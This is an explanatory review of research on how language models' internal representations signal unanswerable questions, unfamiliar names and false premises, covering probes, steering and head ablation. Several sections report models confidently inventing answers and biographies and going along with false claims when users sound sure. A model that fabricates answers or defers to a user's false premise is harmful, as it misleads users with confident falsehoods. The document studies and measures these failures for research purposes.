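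| Questions | Average score if answered | Average score if declined |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | −1.82 | −1.47 |
| Answerable | +1.43 | +1.56 |

The unanswerable questions that the model answered look more unanswerable than the ones it declined. Slobodkin and colleagues found the opposite on questions with passages, where the wrongly answered questions lay between the answerable ones and the correctly declined ones. Du and Hu also found that, in maths and code tests, the questions models flagged lay further along the impossibility direction, on average, than the ones they answered.

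The new result is statistically clear but small. The two groups of unanswerable questions differ by 0.35, about a ninth of the distance between the class averages. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, then about 59% of the time a randomly chosen answered question looks more unanswerable than a randomly chosen declined one.

The choice of layer may explain the conflict with Slobodkin and colleagues. They plotted the last layer, where the wording of an upcoming refusal should matter more than at layer 15, near the middle of Llama.

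The kind of question may also matter. In both classes, the declined questions score slightly closer to the answerable end, perhaps because the model mostly declines requests for a specific fact, which look answerable, and discusses matters of taste or philosophy, which don't. The experimenters suggest instead that sillier questions may draw the model into a sillier persona. Breaking the scores down by SelfAware's five kinds of question would help test both ideas.

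Errors by the judge could also have produced the pattern. A reply that sets out several views on the origin of the universe and notes that scientists disagree counts as an abstention here, but a 3-billion-parameter judge might count it as an answer. The experimenters checked 15 judgments by hand and agreed with all of them, which still allows an error rate of up to about 18%. If the judge missed such abstentions mainly on the most open-ended questions, the answered group would wrongly include many of the questions that look most unanswerable.

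The experiment covers one model. It shows that a probe can separate the classes even though the model's abstentions do not reflect the difference. Because the experiment never alters the model's hidden states, it does not show whether the direction at layer 15 affects the reply.

### Directions taken from passages

A probe trained on SelfAware may learn any difference between that dataset's answerable and unanswerable questions. Lavi and colleagues avoided this by computing directions from other datasets, which pair questions with passages, and testing them on SelfAware. With their original thresholds, these directions scored an F1 of 46 to 57. Resetting the threshold raised F1 to 71 for the MuSiQue direction, 74 for the SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions directions, and 79 for the RepLiQA direction.

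The first set of scores is poor. If they average the F1 of the two classes, as the study's main results do, a baseline that calls every question in the full SelfAware dataset answerable would score 41. The second set shows that the directions rank SelfAware questions fairly well, although setting the threshold again required labeled examples from the new dataset.

This result is better evidence for a shared signal than a high score from a probe trained on SelfAware. Both classes in the passage datasets consist of factual questions, so a direction computed from them is unlikely to reflect the tendency of philosophical questions to be unanswerable. However, SelfAware's two halves differ in so many ways that even an unrelated direction might partly separate them. A comparison with random directions would show how much of the F1 comes from these differences.

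### Wrong answers and missing answers

SelfAware's answerable questions include many that a given model gets wrong. If the unanswerability signal reflected gaps in the model's own knowledge, it should mark these questions as unanswerable too. Wagner tested this on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using up to 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions per model.

Wagner measured each model's confidence in its answer by the probability it assigned to the words it generated, and trained a linear classifier on the last prompt token's hidden state to predict whether the question was answerable. The table shows the average scores for Gemma 2 2B in standardized units.

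| Questions | Confidence in the answer | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence separates correct answers from the rest, but barely distinguishes wrong answers to answerable questions from answers to unanswerable ones. The answerability score separates answerable from unanswerable questions, but is almost the same whether the model answered correctly or not. The other four models show much the same pattern.

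The training labels could have caused this, because they put questions the model answered correctly and incorrectly in the same class. Wagner therefore retrained the classifier without the incorrectly answered questions, and it still separated them from the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98. But the classifier could be detecting differences in wording, because the questions a model gets wrong come from the same trivia and reading-comprehension collections as those it gets right.

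Asking a model whether it could answer a question correctly worked well for some models. The replies separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.61 to 0.66 for the Qwen models. The hidden-state classifier reached 0.97 to 0.99 on every model.

Hidden states also contain some information about whether the model will answer correctly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict this from the question alone. The probes worked on new factual datasets but failed on maths word problems. Their scores also correlated with "I don't know" replies.

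### Features for known and unknown names

Models often answer wrongly because they have learned little about the person or thing in question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a sign of this in Google's Gemma 2 models. They read the hidden state at the last token of the name rather than at the end of the prompt.

Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

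h ≈ b + Σ aⱼdⱼ, summed over all features j

Each direction dⱼ is called a feature, and aⱼ measures how active it is. Training keeps nearly all the aⱼ at zero for any one token, in the hope that each feature will correspond to something recognizable.

Ferrando and colleagues asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They scored each feature on each of the four types by subtracting the share of known names that activated it from the share of unknown names that did. They then chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the types, so a feature that scored 0.6 on every type would beat one that scored 0.9 on players and 0.2 on songs. They chose a feature for known names in the same way.

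The best features were in the middle layers and reacted to small changes in a name. The known-name feature activated on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-name feature activated on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and on "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature's direction made it decline nearly all of them, and adding the known-name direction slightly reduced refusals. This was an extreme change, because the added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state. A gentler test supports the result, since refusals fell sharply when the researchers edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

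The features came from the base model, but developers teach models to decline such questions later, during instruction tuning. Tuning therefore seems to have linked abstention to a signal the model already had. Du and Hu also found their impossibility signal in base models.

The same features affect how the model looks up facts. Certain attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens, carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend less to unknown names, and adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention even to famous ones.

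### Declining as the default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes more fully how familiarity and abstention interact in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced which features activated or suppressed one another as the model processed a prompt.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a group of "can't answer" features that the chat format activates regardless of the question, so the model declines by default. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers because the familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't activate the "known answer" features, so the model declines. When the researchers activated those features artificially, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

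The default depends on the chat format. The model answered "pickleball" when it was given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without that format.

This account is based on a few traced prompts, and Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so a familiar name must also suppress abstention through other routes.

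### How a half-familiar name leads to a made-up answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a researcher it had apparently learned little about. Asked for one by the better-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The tracing suggests the following steps:

1. The chat format activates the "can't answer" features.
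2. Karpathy's name activates some of the known-name features, though less strongly than Jordan's does.
3. These suppress the "can't answer" features enough for the model to start an answer.
4. The model has no particular paper linked to the name, but it does link the name to deep learning.
5. A famous deep-learning paper is then a likely continuation.

When the researchers strongly suppressed the known-name features, the model declined, which supports the second and third steps.

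A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why partial familiarity is risky. Suppose the model's tendency to decline starts at a strength of 5, familiarity with the name subtracts from it, and the model declines unless some candidate answer is stronger than what remains.

| Question | Familiarity | Strength of declining | Strength of best candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's sport | 5 | 0 | 9 | Correct answer |
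| Batkin's sport | 0 | 5 | 2 | Declines |
| A paper by Karpathy | 4 | 1 | 2 | Made-up answer |

The model's candidate answer for Karpathy is no stronger than the one for Batkin. It answers about Karpathy only because recognizing the name weakens its default of declining to answer, though it can recognize a name without having learned the requested fact.

A strong candidate could also beat the default without any familiarity. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models about invented subjects, using 200 questions for each of 15 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a star's constellation. For each relation, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the model's representation of the answer from its representation of the subject:

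o ≈ Ws + b

Here s represents the subject and o the answer. They fitted W and b on real examples, then measured how much closer in direction the formula's prediction was to the true answer than s was. Across the 15 relations, models tended to make up answers more often where the fit was better, with a correlation of 0.58 to 0.84 depending on the model.

For instance, the formula fits constellations well, and one model placed the invented star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius. Lu and colleagues suggest that such a formula lets a model produce a plausible answer for any subject, real or not. In the toy calculation, this would raise Batkin's candidate from 2 to 6, enough to beat the default. But the evidence is only a correlation, and a relation with few possible answers may also be easier to guess. Lu and colleagues' controls reduce the second concern but don't remove it.

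### Familiarity without abstention

Some models do not abstain when a name is unfamiliar. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested models on 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. In the largest model from each of four families, a probe on the last prompt token distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. A classifier given only the letters of the names reached 0.79.

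Of the four models, only Google's Gemma-4-12B ever declined to answer. Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B each gave 1,600 answers without a refusal. Qwen3-14B answered every question even though most of its answers were wrong for 233 of the 240 real names tested. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes a similar split, in which some models often decline questions about little-known people and others always produce a confident biography. Declining by default therefore results from how developers train particular models.

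Gemma-4-12B's abstention rate also depended on the type of name. The model declined to answer 52% to 64% of the time for real people but only 3% for cities. This difference seems to reflect a tendency to decline biographical questions more than what the model had learned about each name.

Brzezinka then steered Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction, the average hidden state for 42 well-known athletes minus that for 42 obscure and invented ones. Steering toward "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering toward "familiar" cut the rate for obscure and invented ones from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. Random directions of the same length produced garbled text and no refusals.

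Brzezinka used much smaller steering vectors than Ferrando and colleagues. From the figures given, a vector about 13% as long as a typical hidden state was enough to end the refusals, and one about 39% as long made the model decline to answer about every well-known athlete. However, Brzezinka applied the vectors at every token, including the reply's, and tested them on the same names used to compute the direction. The experiment shows that familiarity can control abstention in this model, but not that the familiarity present before the reply normally does.

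### An unknown name is not an unanswerable question

A familiarity detector would flag a question about an obscure athlete's birthplace and pass one about which stock will be the top performer in 10 years, the opposite of what a perfect unanswerability detector would do.

A detector for unanswerable questions and a detector for unknown names should both flag questions about invented things. Wagner used such questions to test how far the two signals overlap, asking Gemma 2 2B ordinary factual questions about real and invented countries. A probe trained on SelfAware separated the real countries from the invented ones with an AUROC of 0.76, and a probe trained on the country questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware. The signals therefore overlap somewhat, at least in this small model.

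The contrast was sharper for the model's confidence in its own answers, which separated real from invented countries with an AUROC of 0.90. Even a classifier trained on confidence scored only 0.56 on SelfAware. This model's confidence was clearly lower for unfamiliar names, but mostly not for questions that nobody can answer.

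## Questions that rest on a false premise

FalseQA includes the question "When did China become a member of the EU?" Asking when something happened presupposes that it did. The reply "in 1995" accepts that presupposition, and so does "I don't know when", which leaves only the date in doubt. A good reply has to point out that China never joined.

A model can reliably detect a false premise only if it has the relevant knowledge and uses it to check the premise before answering. For example, a model may answer "How many eyes does the sun have?" with a number even if it has learned that the sun has no eyes. There is fairly good evidence that language models often have the knowledge but skip the check. The evidence that their hidden states indicate a false premise is much weaker than the evidence that they indicate when a passage lacks the answer to a question.

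### Models that know the premise is false

In 2023, Hu and colleagues gave five models false-premise questions and then asked about each premise directly. GPT-3 answered that tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs but also, when asked directly, that tigers don't lay eggs. The researchers report that all five models answered the direct questions correctly, but their paper shows MACAW, the smallest of the five, answering "Yes" when asked whether tigers lay eggs.

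Their explanation is that false premises are rare in ordinary text, so models are trained on few examples of how to object to one. After training on 256 false-premise questions, models of more than a billion parameters could tell these questions from their corrected versions with over 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. So few examples can hardly teach a model which animals lay eggs or which countries belong to the EU, so the models must mostly have learned to use facts they already had.

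A model also trained on general questions detected 86.7% of FalseQA's false premises and flagged only 1.4% of general questions. The 1.4% probably understates the false-alarm rate, because the general questions came from elsewhere and don't resemble FalseQA's.

Some of FalseQA's labels are also debatable. The dataset labels "Why carbon dioxide is composed of oxygen?" as a false-premise question, but carbon dioxide does contain oxygen. "None" is also a valid answer to the question about the sun's eyes.

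### Tracing the failure to attention heads

FalseQA's premises are mostly absurd. Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, used premises that are only slightly wrong. They took facts about films and prizes from the database Wikidata and kept those that a model stated correctly when asked. They replaced one part of each fact with something false and built a question on the altered fact. For example, Einstein received the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics, and the false-premise question is why he was awarded the 1920 prize.

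The tests used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Meta's Llama 2. For the larger model, the film set had 4,004 questions, made by putting each of 1,001 facts into four question templates. That model scored 100% on the direct questions and 24.3% on the matching false-premise ones.

The 100% score was guaranteed because Yuan and colleagues had excluded every fact the model got wrong. The 24.3% score is the real finding, and it depends heavily on wording. The model scored 52.1%, 42.1%, 2.3% and 0.8% on the four templates, which all used the same facts.

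The scoring also counted a reply as correct only if it contained the true name or date, so a reply that rejected the premise without giving the right fact got no credit. Even when a model can produce one right answer, that answer doesn't always show that another is wrong. Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911, for example, but she also won one in 1903.

To find where the false detail does its damage, Yuan and colleagues followed each question with an incomplete sentence asking for the true fact. They measured the score the model gave to the right completion, then tested one attention head at a time:

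1. Run the model on the question and store the output of every head.
2. Replace the false detail with a placeholder such as "XX", run the model again and store the outputs.
3. Run the original question once more, giving one head its output from step 2 and holding all the others at their outputs from step 1.

The head's influence is the score of the right completion in step 3 minus its score in step 1. A large positive influence means that the head's response to the false detail was lowering the right completion's score.

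A few heads had far more influence than the rest, mostly in the first 16 layers of the smaller model. Yuan and colleagues examined two of them and found that they attend mainly to nearby words. They conclude that such heads process the false detail without connecting it to the subject of the question, and that this causes the failure. Two heads are little evidence for this, and many heads in the early layers of language models attend mainly to nearby words. The method also tests heads one at a time, so it would miss any that matter only in combination.

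The next experiment provides stronger evidence. Yuan and colleagues zeroed the output of the heads that most often had a large influence, but only at the words stating the false detail. The table shows the share of false-premise questions answered correctly, along with the best result among three earlier methods for making models more truthful.

| Model | Questions | Heads limited | Before | After | Best earlier method |
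|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Films | 5 | 46.5% | 77.7% | 51.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | Films | 15 | 24.3% | 59.0% | 37.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Prizes | 5 | 14.4% | 38.6% | 23.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | Prizes | 20 | 4.8% | 24.3% | 23.6% |

Limiting at most about 1% of the heads raised accuracy by 20 to 35 points. Limiting randomly chosen heads gave no gain on the film questions. For the smaller model, heads found on prize questions worked almost as well on film questions, with about 77% accuracy. For the larger model, accuracy ranged from 38% to 63%, depending on which prize template was used to find the heads.

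As a remedy, though, this can be applied only after someone has found the false premise, because it acts only at the words of the false detail. Zeroing the heads there may also work much as the "XX" does, by making the false detail harder for later layers to read. The model then names the true fact more often, but it has not necessarily detected a conflict.

Yuan and colleagues also report that the model's uncertainty over repeated answers predicts these failures, with an AUROC above 0.9 for the larger model. Their formula groups the correct answers together before measuring uncertainty, so using it also requires knowing the correct answer in advance.

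A later test found almost no benefit from the method. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, took the head numbers reported for the film questions and switched off those heads in four newer open models. On questions about cancer, the share of false premises that each model fully corrected changed by one percentage point. But there is no particular reason to expect the twenty-third head in the second layer of Llama 2 to do the same job as the head with that number in Qwen or Gemma. Reusing the old head numbers is close to picking heads at random, so this result is weak evidence about whether the method would work if someone located the heads afresh.

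### Directions borrowed from other kinds of question

Yuan and colleagues show that a false detail interferes with recall. They don't show that anything in the hidden state marks the question as faulty. Two studies address this more directly, but both use a direction computed from a different kind of unanswerable question.

Lavi and colleagues took their directions from questions with passages and tested them on CREPE, the collection of Reddit questions.

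| Direction from | F1, old threshold | F1, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 46.0 | 61.9 |
| RepLiQA | 36.9 | 61.2 |
| Natural Questions | 42.7 | 60.4 |
| MuSiQue | 35.6 | 59.1 |

As with their SelfAware scores, Lavi and colleagues don't specify whether F1 is an average over both classes. They also don't report the proportion of false-premise questions, which could be half, matching the even split in their passage test sets, or about a quarter, as in CREPE as a whole. The next table shows results for all four combinations. The last column assumes that the direction has the same error rate on both classes after the reset.

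| F1 covers | Share with a false premise | Best F1 from giving every question the same label | Implied balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes, averaged | 50% | 33.3 | 0.59–0.62 |
| Both classes, averaged | 25% | 42.9 | 0.63–0.66 |
| False-premise class | 50% | 66.7 | 0.59–0.62 |
| False-premise class | 25% | 40.0 | 0.74–0.76 |

The reset directions beat a constant rule on three of the four readings and lose to it on the other. If Lavi and colleagues followed the practice of their main experiments, the first row applies and balanced accuracy is about 0.6. The same directions reached about 0.8 when they were moved between passage datasets and reset. So they probably carry some signal on CREPE, but a weak one.

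The reason it is weak is unclear. CREPE's false presuppositions are subtle, and the models may not have learned that many of them are false, in which case their hidden states could not encode this. The models may instead contain this information but not use it to check the question, or they may encode the result of the check along a different direction. Asking the models about each presupposition separately, as Hu and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations.

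Du and Hu ran the other test, as a side check on eight models. They used a direction fitted on impossible maths questions to score FalseQA's test questions, 687 with a false premise and 687 with a true one. The AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.90 across the models.

The top of that range is striking because a direction learned from questions like 84 ÷ 0 would have to carry over to ones like "How far can a fish walk on the street?" The bottom is close to chance and may be even weaker than it looks. For their main results, Du and Hu used a version of AUROC that ignores which way the direction points, so a score of 0.41 would be reported as 0.59. If they did the same here, a 0.59 could come from a model in which false-premise questions scored slightly lower than ordinary ones.

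Question length can't explain the high scores, since it scores only 0.526 on these questions. Strange wording might explain them, because even within FalseQA's closely matched pairs, the false question tends to combine words that seldom go together, such as "tigers" and "eggs". Many impossible maths questions do the same. CREPE's questions come from people who believed their premises, so they should sound more natural. That could be why scores are sometimes higher on FalseQA than on CREPE, though the directions, models and measures also differ.

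This is far less evidence than researchers have gathered on missing passages. The two studies report eight F1 scores and a range of AUROCs, and neither altered the hidden states on false-premise questions to see whether the replies change. Both could also underestimate the signal, because a direction fitted to something else will miss whatever is specific to false premises. A fairer test would be to train a probe on false-premise questions and evaluate it on a separate collection of them.

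### How current models respond

The models in these experiments are small or old. Newer models do better on obvious false premises but still accept many less obvious ones, especially when the user sounds sure.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, took about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge and wrote five queries for each, from mildest to strongest. The first is a neutral question. The second expresses a tentative belief in the claim, and the third a firm belief. The fourth asks for a report supporting the claim, and the fifth demands one with citations. A language model judged whether each reply agreed with the claim, disagreed with it or stayed neutral. The table shows how often models rejected false claims and agreed with true ones, averaged over the five queries.

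| Model | False claims rejected, little or no reasoning | False claims rejected, with reasoning | True claims accepted, little or no reasoning | True claims accepted, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% | 58.1% | 64.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% | 67.2% | 76.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% | 66.3% | 80.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% | 68.3% | 74.3% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 82.8% |
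| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 73.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

Even with reasoning, the models failed to reject 26% to 42% of false claims. On the most insistent queries, they failed to reject 37% to 70%. Reasoning improved overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points, but most of Qwen 3 8B's gain on false claims came from disagreeing more often in general, since it also accepted fewer true claims.

These figures reflect more than the effect of presupposition. They count neutral replies as failures, and the averages include the neutral question, which presupposes nothing. The most insistent queries also include an instruction to argue for the claim, so a model that complies may be following the instruction without accepting the premise.

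Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 replies in which two of the models had supported a false claim after reasoning about it. In 57% of them, the reasoning expressed doubt, so the model had at least begun to check the claim. In most of these cases, the model made small factual errors as it gathered support, then based a confident answer on them.

A small model that ships on phones and laptops did worse. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested the model of roughly 3 billion parameters that Apple makes available to app developers. On 110 false-premise questions, the model abstained or challenged the premise 30.9% of the time and confidently made up an answer the other 69.1%. It wrongly declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, and its balanced accuracy across both sets was 0.65. Some of the false-premise questions ask about things that don't exist,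 so the failure overlaps with the problem of unfamiliar names.

Three open models of similar size made up confident answers to between 7% and 26% of the same questions. The comparison is a little unfair to Apple's model, because Pandey and colleagues counted a made-up answer only if the model rated its confidence at 80 or more out of 100. Apple's model rates nearly everything at about 99, so almost all of its made-up answers would be counted, while another model's would be left out if it rated them below 80.

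### What premise checking costs

One remedy is to make models check premises explicitly. A common method has the model list a question's presuppositions, judge whether each is true, and answer accordingly. Wang and colleagues compared several such methods on four sets of questions and found that the ones that caught more false premises generally did worse on ordinary questions.

The table shows this for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, answering the cancer questions without supporting documents. A language model graded the replies from 1 to 5, where 5 means a clear and accurate correction if the premise is false, or a normal answer without needless doubt if it is true. The last column combines the two average grades, assuming that 13% of questions have a false premise, the share that Wang and colleagues found in 100 questions from real chatbot conversations.

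| Method | False premises graded 5 | True premises graded 5 | Combined grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer the question | 29% | 100% | 4.63 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 96% | 4.65 |
| Prompt tuned on false premises only | 97% | 21% | 2.86 |
| First ask whether the question has a false premise | 92% | 5% | 1.66 |

Asking the model first whether a question has a false premise makes it object to nearly every question. By these grades, asking first would do better than simply answering only if more than about 60% of questions had false premises.

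The weak point is judging whether a presupposition is true. Wang and colleagues gave models presuppositions that were already written out and labeled, so the models did not have to find them. Without documents, Gemini correctly called 93% of the false cancer presuppositions false, but it called only 33% of the true ones true. For OLMo-3-7B, the figures were 100% and 17%. These checkers come close to calling everything false, which would score 100% on a test made up only of false premises. Gemini did much better on simpler facts from Wikidata, at 92% and 74%.

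The prompt tuned on both kinds of question deserves more credit than Wang and colleagues give it when they conclude that simply answering is the best method overall. On the cancer questions, it matches simply answering on the combined grade and fully corrects many more false premises. The combined grade treats all errors alike, although confirming a patient's false belief about cancer may do more harm than adding an unneeded caveat. The figure of 13 questions out of 100 is a rough estimate, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 21%. Wang and colleagues expect a higher share in fields such as medicine.

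The correction rate without any special method also varies a great deal by subject. Gemini with web search fully corrected 82% of the false premises in a set of real search queries, but only 29% of those in the cancer questions.

### Why correcting is harder than abstaining

When a passage lacks the answer, a system that detects this can reply with one fixed sentence. When a question rests on a false premise, the system has to find the wrong assumption, explain what is true instead, and often answer the question the user should have asked. A single score from a hidden state doesn't help with any of these steps. On the scale that Wang and colleagues use, a reply that declines to answer or only questions the claim gets a 3, so a gate that only blocks answers could not score higher.

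Wrongly correcting a user is also more harmful than wrongly abstaining, because it tells the user that something true is false instead of only withholding an answer. Lavi and colleagues' scores on CREPE roughly suggest a detector that correctly classifies about 60% of questions with a false premise and 60% of those without one. Suppose 13% of questions have a false premise. Out of 1,000 questions, this detector would flag 78 of the 130 with a false premise and 348 of the 870 without one, so more than four in five of the users it flagged for correction would have been right.

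## Whether the signal carries over to other questions or only reflects wording

Hidden-state probes trained and tested on the same dataset separate SelfAware's unanswerable questions from its answerable ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, but score only 0.69 to 0.73 on the false presuppositions in CREPE. Wording explains part of the difference. Wagner trained a classifier only on which words each question contained, and it scored 0.87 on SelfAware and 0.59 on CREPE, where every question comes from the same Reddit forum.

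A probe that relied only on wording would still do well on held-out questions from the same dataset, so a high score there does not show that it detects anything beyond wording. To check for this, researchers either measure how well wording alone predicts the labels or test the probe on questions that other people wrote in a different style.

### Four controls

The simplest control is to train a probe on shuffled labels. A score above 0.5 suggests a flaw in the procedure, such as test questions leaking into the training data. Kamiński and colleagues got 0.47 to 0.52 across all six models and all six datasets. This control cannot detect a probe that relies on wording, because shuffling also breaks the link between label and wording.

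A bag-of-words baseline can. It represents each text by the words in it, ignoring their order, and trains an ordinary classifier on that list. The usual version, TF-IDF, gives less weight to words that occur in many texts. In its basic form,

weight of word w in a text = (times w occurs in the text) × log(N / number of texts containing w)

where N is the number of texts. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two such reference points. The floor is the score that simple inputs, such as the words, already allow. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could get from the full input. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

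(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe score of 0.95 is weak evidence of a signal beyond wording if a classifier given only the words reaches 0.94, but strong evidence if that classifier reaches 0.5. Garg applied text-only baselines to four influential probing studies, on geography, the board game Othello, truth and user demographics. Some of their claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others.

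Minimally edited pairs address the problem in the data. The two versions of a question differ in only one detail, so a classifier cannot use topic or style to predict the label, although it might still use the edited detail.

The last control removes word information from the hidden state. Kamiński and colleagues fit a linear map that predicts each hidden state h from the TF-IDF weights x of its text, then keep only what the map fails to predict:

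r = h − (Bx + c)

They fit B and c on the training questions alone. A probe trained on r cannot use information that a weighted sum of word counts would supply. The method can remove too much, because a word like "will" is part of what makes a question about the future unanswerable. It can also remove too little, since word order and sentence structure stay in r.

### How much the words give away

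SQuAD 2.0 does well on these checks. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested on 1,312 of its questions, one answerable and one unanswerable per paragraph, so that the paragraph itself could not reveal the label. Classifiers given only words or text lengths were barely better than guessing.

RepLiQA's invented documents stop a model from answering from memory, but its labels can still be predicted without checking whether the document answers the question. A classifier given only the questions had an AUROC of 0.982. Another, given only the number of words in the question and in the document, had a balanced accuracy of 0.953, higher than either of Zhang and colleagues' hidden-state probes.

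| Dataset | Measure | Words alone | Hidden-state probe | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Balanced accuracy | 0.51–0.54 | 0.87–0.89 | Zhang and colleagues |
| CREPE | AUROC | 0.59 | 0.69–0.73 | Wagner |
| SelfAware | AUROC | 0.94 | about 0.995 | Kamiński and colleagues |
| RepLiQA | AUROC | 0.98 | 0.99–1.00 | Zhang and colleagues |

The two highest probe scores come from the two datasets where words do nearly all the work.

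Success on RepLiQA proves little, since a direction computed from another dataset might happen to line up with whatever distinguishes RepLiQA's questions, but transfer from RepLiQA to other datasets is harder to attribute to wording. On Qwen2.5-7B, Luo and colleagues found that a vector computed from RepLiQA correctly classified 83.7% of SQuAD 2.0 items, close to the 85.6% for SQuAD's own vector. Word cues specific to RepLiQA could not have produced that accuracy on SQuAD 2.0, where words predict almost nothing about whether a question is answerable.

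A bag-of-words classifier is still a weak baseline for questions with passages, because it cannot compare the question with the passage. A classifier that counted how many of the question's words appear near one another in the passage might do better. The SQuAD result rules out vocabulary alone as the explanation for the signal, but the signal could still reflect other shortcuts, such as this kind of word overlap.

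### Why one baseline scored far below chance

Kamiński and colleagues report that TF-IDF scored 0.48 on MuSiQue and only 0.24 on SUM, the set of edited competition problems. They conclude that the minimal pairs in both datasets make it fail. But 0.24 is much worse than guessing and needs an explanation.

The likely cause is how they split the data. They describe keeping related items together only for conversations, so one half of a SUM pair could have been in the training data and the other in the test data. In that case, because the two texts share nearly all their words but have opposite labels, a word classifier gives the test question the label of its training counterpart, which is always wrong.

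The hidden-state probes did well despite the same problem, so they cannot have relied mainly on the words that the two versions share. However, the word classifier's score of 0.24 does not prove that the edits leave no clue. Replacing a range of numbers with "some positive integers" puts a vague phrase into the unanswerable version, and a word classifier might learn to detect such phrases if its training data excluded both halves of every test pair. The proper baseline for SUM is probably above 0.24, and nobody has reported it.

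In the published figures, TF-IDF, which uses words alone, scored at least 0.44 below the probe on all four maths and passage datasets. No probe can score above 1, so TF-IDF scored at most 0.56 on the other two, UMWP and SQuAD 2.0.

### How the choice of unanswerable examples shapes the probe

Deleting the passage is a convenient way to create an unanswerable example. To test what a probe learns from such examples, Zhang and colleagues trained one set of probes on unanswerable SQuAD questions with their original passages and another on the same questions with the passages left blank. Both sets of probes were trained on the same answerable examples.

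Probes trained on examples with blank passages had an AUROC of 0.998 to 1.000 on test examples that also had blank passages, but only 0.534 to 0.924, depending on the model and layer, on test examples with real passages that lacked the answer. In one early trial, a probe's balanced accuracy was 1.000 on the blank passages and 0.500 on the real ones. Detecting a missing passage is easy at any of the layers tested, so the near-perfect scores could not be used to predict which layer would work on realistic examples.

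Zhang and colleagues then picked the layer using real passages and recalibrated both kinds of probe on the same labeled examples. On new SQuAD articles, probes trained on blanks reached an AUROC of 0.923 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.904 for Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.947 and 0.934 for probes trained on real passages. Recalibration cannot change how a probe ranks questions, so the remaining gap reflects a slightly worse direction in the probes trained on blanks.

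The probes trained on blanks did surprisingly well. Every test item had a passage, so a probe that had learned only to check for one would have scored 0.5. The representation of a prompt with a missing passage therefore resembles, in some way, that of a prompt whose passage lacks the answer. When the probes used a difference in means instead of logistic regression, training on blanks sometimes worked slightly better than training on real passages.

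Matched examples also seem to give directions that influence the model's replies more. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* compares two ways of collecting examples for a difference in means. One takes the classes from separate datasets, and the other uses 64 pairs built on a shared template, such as "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" and the same question about an invented novel. For ambiguous questions, one question in the pair might ask when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out, and the other might leave out the year, which makes it ambiguous because more than one film has that name.

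Steering Qwen3-4B along directions derived from template pairs changed its abstention rate more than steering along directions derived from separate datasets, and it had a visible effect at lower strengths. The directions from separate datasets presumably also capture differences in genre, so part of each vector doesn't affect abstention. The comparison somewhat favors the templates, because the researchers built the test questions the same way as the template pairs.

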